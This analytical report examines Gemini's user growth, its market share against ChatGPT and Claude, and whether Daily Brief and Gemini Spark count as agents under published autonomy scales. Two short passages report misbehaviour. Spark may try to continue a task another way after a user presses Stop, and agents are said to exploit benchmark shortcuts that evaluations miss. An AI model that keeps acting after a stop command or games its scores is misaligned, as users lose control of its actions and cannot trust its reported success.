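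The size of the gap between Gemini and ChatGPT depends on whose count of Gemini users is right. In March 2025, Gemini had about 58% as many monthly users as ChatGPT. Sensor Tower's estimates for May 2026 put the figure at 60%, which would mean that Gemini had hardly gained on ChatGPT. Replacing Sensor Tower's estimate of 662 million Gemini users with Google's own figure of 900 million raises it to about 82%. Since the March 2025 figure for Gemini also came from Google, 82% is the fairer comparison with the earlier 58%. Sensor Tower may have missed many people who use Gemini only as their phone's assistant, or Google may count people whom an outside analyst would leave out.

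### Market shares and Comscore's US data

Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share of the market at 46.4% at the end of May, Gemini's at 27.7% and Claude's at 10.3%. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported the drop as a first, but Apptopia, another tracking company, had already put ChatGPT's app share at 45.3% in early 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*). The companies evidently define the market differently. Sensor Tower's percentages fit a total of about 2.4 billion monthly users across all assistants, apparently with people who use two counted twice. ChatGPT's share can therefore fall because other assistants gain users, even if ChatGPT loses none.

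Comscore measures prompts, which are a better guide to how much people use each assistant. *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Comscore's data come from 500,000 to 1 million people who agreed to have their activity tracked.

| Assistant | Share of US prompts, January 2026 | Share of US prompts, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 50% |
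| Gemini | 17% | 30% |
| Claude | 2% | 11% |

These shares cover seven assistants, and Rijo noted that Comscore gave no margins of error. Comscore's previous report put Gemini's share at 23% in March, but it compared only three assistants and left out Claude, so the 23% is not comparable with the figures in the two columns.

Comscore also found that Gemini's US visitors rose from 11 million in March 2025 to 30 million in March 2026, while ChatGPT's rose from 56 million to 87 million. Gemini's growth of about 2.7 times is close to what Google reported worldwide, which makes Google's trend more believable. The totals are harder to reconcile, because 30 million would be only about 4% of Gemini's users worldwide. Comscore found fewer US visitors on phones (14 million) than on computers (17 million), which is odd for an assistant that comes with Android. Comscore may count visits to the app or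 website but miss many of the requests people make by voice.

### Growth after the redesign

Google announced the 900 million users and the sevenfold growth in requests on the day it released the redesign, so the redesign cannot have caused either. Only the later figures could reflect any effect.

Growth does not appear to have sped up after the redesign. Between early February and the redesign, Google's totals rose by about 150 million, or 43 million a month. In the 12 weeks afterward, they rose by about 100 million, or 36 million a month. The totals are so rounded that this difference is too small to mean much.

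Comscore's data for US computers point to an early-summer slowdown. *Comscore: ChatGPT losing market share to Gemini, Claude* (Keys, 2026) reported that conversations with Gemini had grown from 8 million to 89 million in a year but had slowed just after the redesign. School holidays are a more likely explanation than the new menus, because conversations fell around the same time for two chatbots that had not adopted Neural Expressive: Claude's from nearly 40 million in April to 22.3 million in June, and ChatGPT's from 244 million in March to 168 million in June.

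The growth that did occur also can't be credited to the redesign, because Google changed too many other things around the same time. It released Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Omni video model on the same day as the redesign, and Omni drew more people to make videos in the app. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) lists the Pixel 11 phones, another new model and the arrival of Gemini in Chrome on Android, all in the month that the app passed a billion users. Meanwhile, more phones were moving from Assistant to Gemini.

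Google would need a comparison group to isolate the effect of the design. It could have kept the old design for a random 1% of accounts for two months, given them the same models as everyone else, and checked which group came back more often. Daily Brief allows a rougher comparison between the US, where Google made it free in September, and Canada, where Google did not release it. If Americans then began opening the app on more days and Canadians did not, the brief would be a plausible cause. Google often tries a design on some accounts first, as it did with the model picker, so it may already have this kind of evidence. It has not published any, and it does not break down its user figures by country.

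## Whether the new app is "agentic"

On the day Google announced the 900 million users, Pichai said the company was "firmly in our agentic Gemini era". He didn't define "agentic", but his examples suggest what he meant. Gemini Spark takes actions for the user. Spark and the new "information agents" in Search keep working after the user leaves. Daily Brief, which he called "another out-of-the-box agent", appears in the morning without the user asking for it.

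Whether the Gemini app is agentic depends on which of three abilities the term is taken to require: acting, working in the background, or contacting the user unprompted. These abilities are separate. For example, a weather alert arrives unprompted but does nothing else, and Gemini can delete an email on request while the user watches.

### How researchers define an agent

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that researchers have used "agent" in conflicting ways since the 1970s, and that companies still do. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition emphasises that the language model directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree, with five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time.

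Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed a yes-or-no test because they were choosing products for a catalogue of 30 widely used agents. A product had to meet four criteria:

- Autonomy: it makes important decisions without constant input from the user.
- Goals: it breaks a broad goal into steps and can reliably use tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions.
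- Actions: it chooses its own tools and has write access to a computer, so it can change things as well as read them.
- Generality: it copes with vague instructions and new kinds of task.

The scale used for autonomy comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) and is based on the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request and waits for approval before acting on its own suggestions |
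| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it gets stuck or needs permission for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent never asks; the user can only watch or shut it down |

The Index required at least Level 2. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same scale to help organisations assess the agents they build and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

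Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which for them includes the capacity to carry out an action. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask the user what to do would have more agency and less autonomy. The distinction is useful for the Gemini app because Daily Brief resembles the calculator agent.

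### Applying the criteria to the app

The roles in the last column are the closest matches on this scale, since Google has not published any of its own.

| Part of the app | What starts it | What it does alone | What it can change outside the chat | User's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated layouts | A question | May search the web and write code | Nothing | Operator |
| Gemini Live, since August | A spoken request | Mostly short actions; passes longer jobs to Spark | Mail and some other connected apps | Operator |
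| Daily Brief | The time of day | Reads, ranks and writes a list | Nothing until the user accepts a suggestion | Observer overnight, operator in the morning |
| Gemini Spark | A request, a set time or an event | Many steps, over hours or days | Mail, calendar, files and websites | Mostly approver |

Generated layouts are more agentic than they look. When Google's research prototype planned a running route, the model chose a form, searched for places, wrote a program and requested pictures. That is close to the work of an agent by Anthropic's definition. But the result is still an answer to a question. A student who asks about the Moon's orbit gets a simulation that changes nothing outside the chat, so the layout fails the Index's test for actions.

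In May, Live was mainly for conversation, though it could already use some connected apps. Since August, users have also been able to archive or delete Gmail messages by voice. This gives Live write access to Gmail, but when a user says "delete that one", the user has made the decision and Gemini only carries it out.

The relationship changes when Live passes a job to Spark. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever issues the request, which can be another AI system. Under this definition, Live becomes Spark's user, and the person is one step further from the work. Joshi presents it as an advantage that people never need to know which tool a request requires. That is convenient, but asking Live about the day's schedule carries very different risks from telling it to reorganise the schedule, and people should be able to tell when they have moved from one to the other.

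### The case for and against calling Daily Brief an agent

Daily Brief does a job that people hire assistants to do. Without being asked, Gemini reads the user's mail, decides what matters and suggests how to deal with it. It does this for mail that no developer could have anticipated, and it adjusts later briefs to the user's feedback. OpenAI's definition fits well, since sorting the morning's mail is a task and Gemini completes it independently. Daily Brief would also get some credit on all five of Lassiter and Bent's dimensions. It has more autonomy than many products that people call agents, because nobody has to start or supervise it.

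The brief itself changes nothing in Ruth's affairs. Gemini tells her that the dentist moved her appointment, but it doesn't update her calendar. It may offer to draft a reply to her client, but she has to send it. Feng and colleagues put systems that suggest actions and wait for approval at Level 1. The overnight reading produces only a list, though it resembles Level 5 because it needs no involvement from Ruth.

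Daily Brief also fails the Index's tests for actions and generality. It has one standing job, and Ruth can't give it a different one. It may fail the test for goals too. If an ordinary program fetches the same mail, calendar and chats every night and passes them to a model, the model writes the list without choosing any tools. Google has not explained how Daily Brief gathers this material.

The case against calling Daily Brief "agentic" is stronger. It works unprompted, which is an important part of being an agent, but it cannot act, so it is closer to a personalised newspaper than to an assistant. Google also uses the word "proactive", which is more accurate.

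Calling an app an agent affects what people expect of it. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which people were unsure what agents could do and sometimes misunderstood when they needed to take over. Some hesitated to give instructions because they did not know how far the agent would go. A person who hears that Daily Brief is an agent could assume it has answered the client, or avoid it for fear that it will.

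### What Spark can do

Spark meets all four of the Index's criteria. It runs on virtual machines in Google's data centres, so it can continue when the user's laptop is closed. In *Google's I/O conference showed how the company is being completely rebuilt*, Oreskovic and Goldman (2026) call it a "persistent agent", which keeps working and remembers the context instead of answering once. At launch, it combined Gemini 3.5 with the software behind Antigravity, Google's platform for building agents. That software lets a model carry out a long series of steps.

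Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* divides the user's instructions into three kinds. A task is a goal, such as planning a business trip to London. A schedule sets when Spark starts, either at a certain time or after an event such as a flight delay. A skill is a set of reusable instructions for a particular kind of work. Spark can run up to 15 tasks at once, and they count toward the user's ordinary Gemini allowance.

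Spark can reschedule or cancel calendar events, reply to emails, and edit or delete files in Drive. It can run code on a remote computer and use websites through a remote browser or the user's own Chrome, where it can reach every site they are signed in to.

Suppose Ruth asks Spark to look for job offers from clients at 8 a.m. every weekday, compare them with her calendar and prepare replies. On the Tuesday in the earlier example, the client wrote at 7:40, too late for Daily Brief, to say the job had gone to someone else. Spark should find that message and take no action on the offer. If the job were still open, Spark could check her existing deadlines, draft an acceptance and ask her to approve it. Ruth has to think of this task and describe it, whereas Daily Brief needs no instructions.

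Google began connecting Spark to other companies' services in the summer. It added Canva, Instacart and OpenTable on 1 July, and Dropbox and the property site Zillow on 7 July (Google, *What's new for Gemini Spark*, 2026). Since 29 June, users have also been able to add services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software.

### Who approves Spark's actions

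Google says Spark is designed to ask for confirmation before certain actions, including sending messages, changing data, making purchases and submitting web forms. It also asks before each task that involves browsing, and may hand the browser to the user when a site needs a password or payment details. A user who steps in only for these requests is an approver, at Level 4.

The same person can also watch the steps, change the instructions or take over the remote browser. Those controls belong to lower levels, and Feng and colleagues placed Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, at Level 2. Spark's level therefore depends on how people use it. Ruth could collaborate with it on a trip one afternoon and do no more than approve its actions the next morning.

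Feng and colleagues warn that people who have stopped paying attention may approve actions automatically. This seems a particular danger with routine schedules, because few people will carefully check the next draft after 30 sensible ones.

Spark's controls also have gaps. Google says users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline. If they press Stop in Chrome's side panel, Gemini may try to continue the task another way, perhaps in the remote browser. To cancel the whole task, they have to press the separate Stop button in Spark's text box.

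The help page calls Spark "an experimental feature in early development" and describes active supervision as the most important protection. It advises against scheduling tasks that use sensitive information. *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), from Google's Australian team, promotes Spark as working quietly even when the user's phone is locked. Both descriptions may be accurate, but people can't supervise an agent while they are asleep. Spark is best suited to overnight jobs where a mistake is easy to reverse, such as collecting news or sorting files into folders.

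### Spark's availability since May

Google released Spark in stages. It planned to release it to US Ultra subscribers the week after the May conference. On 17 June it began a wider release that excluded ten places, including Canada, India, Japan and all of the European Economic Area. By mid-July Google had begun adding most of those places for Ultra subscribers, though not Nigeria or the European markets. US Pro subscribers began getting access on 16 July, which cut the lowest price for access from $99.99 a month to $19.99. Australian Pro subscribers followed over the next few weeks.

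The name Tasks is recent. Carson's (2026) Engadget guide, *How to use Google Gemini to automate tasks*, still called the feature Spark on 12 October.

### Reviews of Spark

After an early test of Spark for The Verge, Peters (2026) wrote in *Gemini's new AI agent is about as good as Google's demo* that it was "shockingly good" at doing things on his behalf, but he doubted that it was worth the money and the possible loss of privacy. The price is a weaker objection now that Americans can get Spark with the Pro plan, but the privacy objection still applies because Spark needs access to a great deal of personal information to be useful.

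WIRED's reviewer gave Spark access to emails, documents and a calendar and had it plan a birthday party. Spark failed to recognise that the reviewer's boyfriend was the most important person to include (Rogers, *Google's Gemini Spark AI Agent Plans a Birthday Party*). The mistake shows a limit of learning about someone from their files, since people email colleagues often but may hardly ever email the person they live with. A confirmation request would catch this error only if the user noticed who was missing from the list.

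Later reviews were more positive. Singh (2026), in *Gemini Spark is almost a dream AI assistant*, had come to use Spark instinctively for work within Google's services, and compared it to a meticulous researcher. But Singh had also used a rival agent, Perplexity Computer, extensively, and that made Spark's limits clear. TechRadar's *I tried Gemini Spark in Chrome and it's the perfect AI* recommends it for boring jobs on the web. The reviewers broadly agree that Spark can finish real tasks, which no one can say of Daily Brief. Their experiences can't establish how often Spark fails, because that would require giving it many tasks and repeating them.

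### Tests of the models behind it

Princeton University publishes results from repeated tests of this kind for Gemini models, though not for Spark itself. One set simulates airline customer service, with requests such as changing a flight. Another, GAIA, consists of questions that require searching and other tools. Consistency, which has a maximum of 1, measures how similar a model's results are when it repeats a task.

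| Model | Airline tasks correct | Airline consistency | GAIA tasks correct | GAIA consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.75 | 46.7% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.78 | 79.2% | 0.75 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash, the app's main model in May, was far more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash but only slightly more consistent. Someone who delegates the same job every week needs both accuracy and consistency. If the job worked one week, they will probably check it less carefully the next.

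An 80% success rate is also a bigger problem for errands than for questions. If Ruth gave an agent five errands a week, each with an 80% chance of success, it would complete all five correctly in about one week out of three. Her errands may be easier than the test tasks, and Spark can ask her for help, so its success rate for her could be much higher. The app also now uses the Gemini 4 models, which are not in these results.

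Benchmark scores can also make an agent look better than it is. Lassiter and Bent report that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their scores, and that evaluations seldom detect or penalise this. Shortcuts are especially hard to notice when an agent works in the background. A user who watches an agent book a table can see whether the booking went through, but someone who reads a report the next morning has to trust it or check with the restaurant.

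Feng and colleagues propose a kind of test that measures how much supervision an agent needs. The tester first lets the agent attempt a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the tester repeats the tasks and allows approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches the target. For Spark, this would be more useful than a single score because people could decide which jobs it can safely do unsupervised.

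### How much people delegate to Gemini

On 28 October, Pichai told investors that people were already using the Gemini app not just to ask questions but "to do things, including complex, multi-step agentic queries," Rijo reported. This is probably true, since some of the app's billion users have certainly given Spark a task. But Google has released no figure showing whether a large number of them have, which matters more.

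In July, Pichai said that Antigravity had more than 2.4 million weekly users and that developers had downloaded Google's kit for building business agents nearly 70 million times. He gave no usage figure for Spark, perhaps because it had only just reached US Pro subscribers, though that explanation was less convincing by October.

Most of the billion users probably couldn't have used Spark, which still required a Pro or Ultra subscription in late August. Google does not disclose how many people have one. Pichai may also have been counting other activities. Making a picture, adding an appointment and setting a timer are all ways to "do things" with the app, and people were doing them before the agentic era. A long research request might also count as a "multi-step agentic query", although it produces a report and doesn't change anything in the user's accounts.

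Google could measure delegation directly by reporting how many people have Spark complete at least one task a month, and how many use it again. It could measure quality by how often users reject or correct the emails and purchases Spark asks them to confirm. A falling rejection rate would suggest that Spark was making fewer mistakes, provided that users were still reading the confirmation requests.
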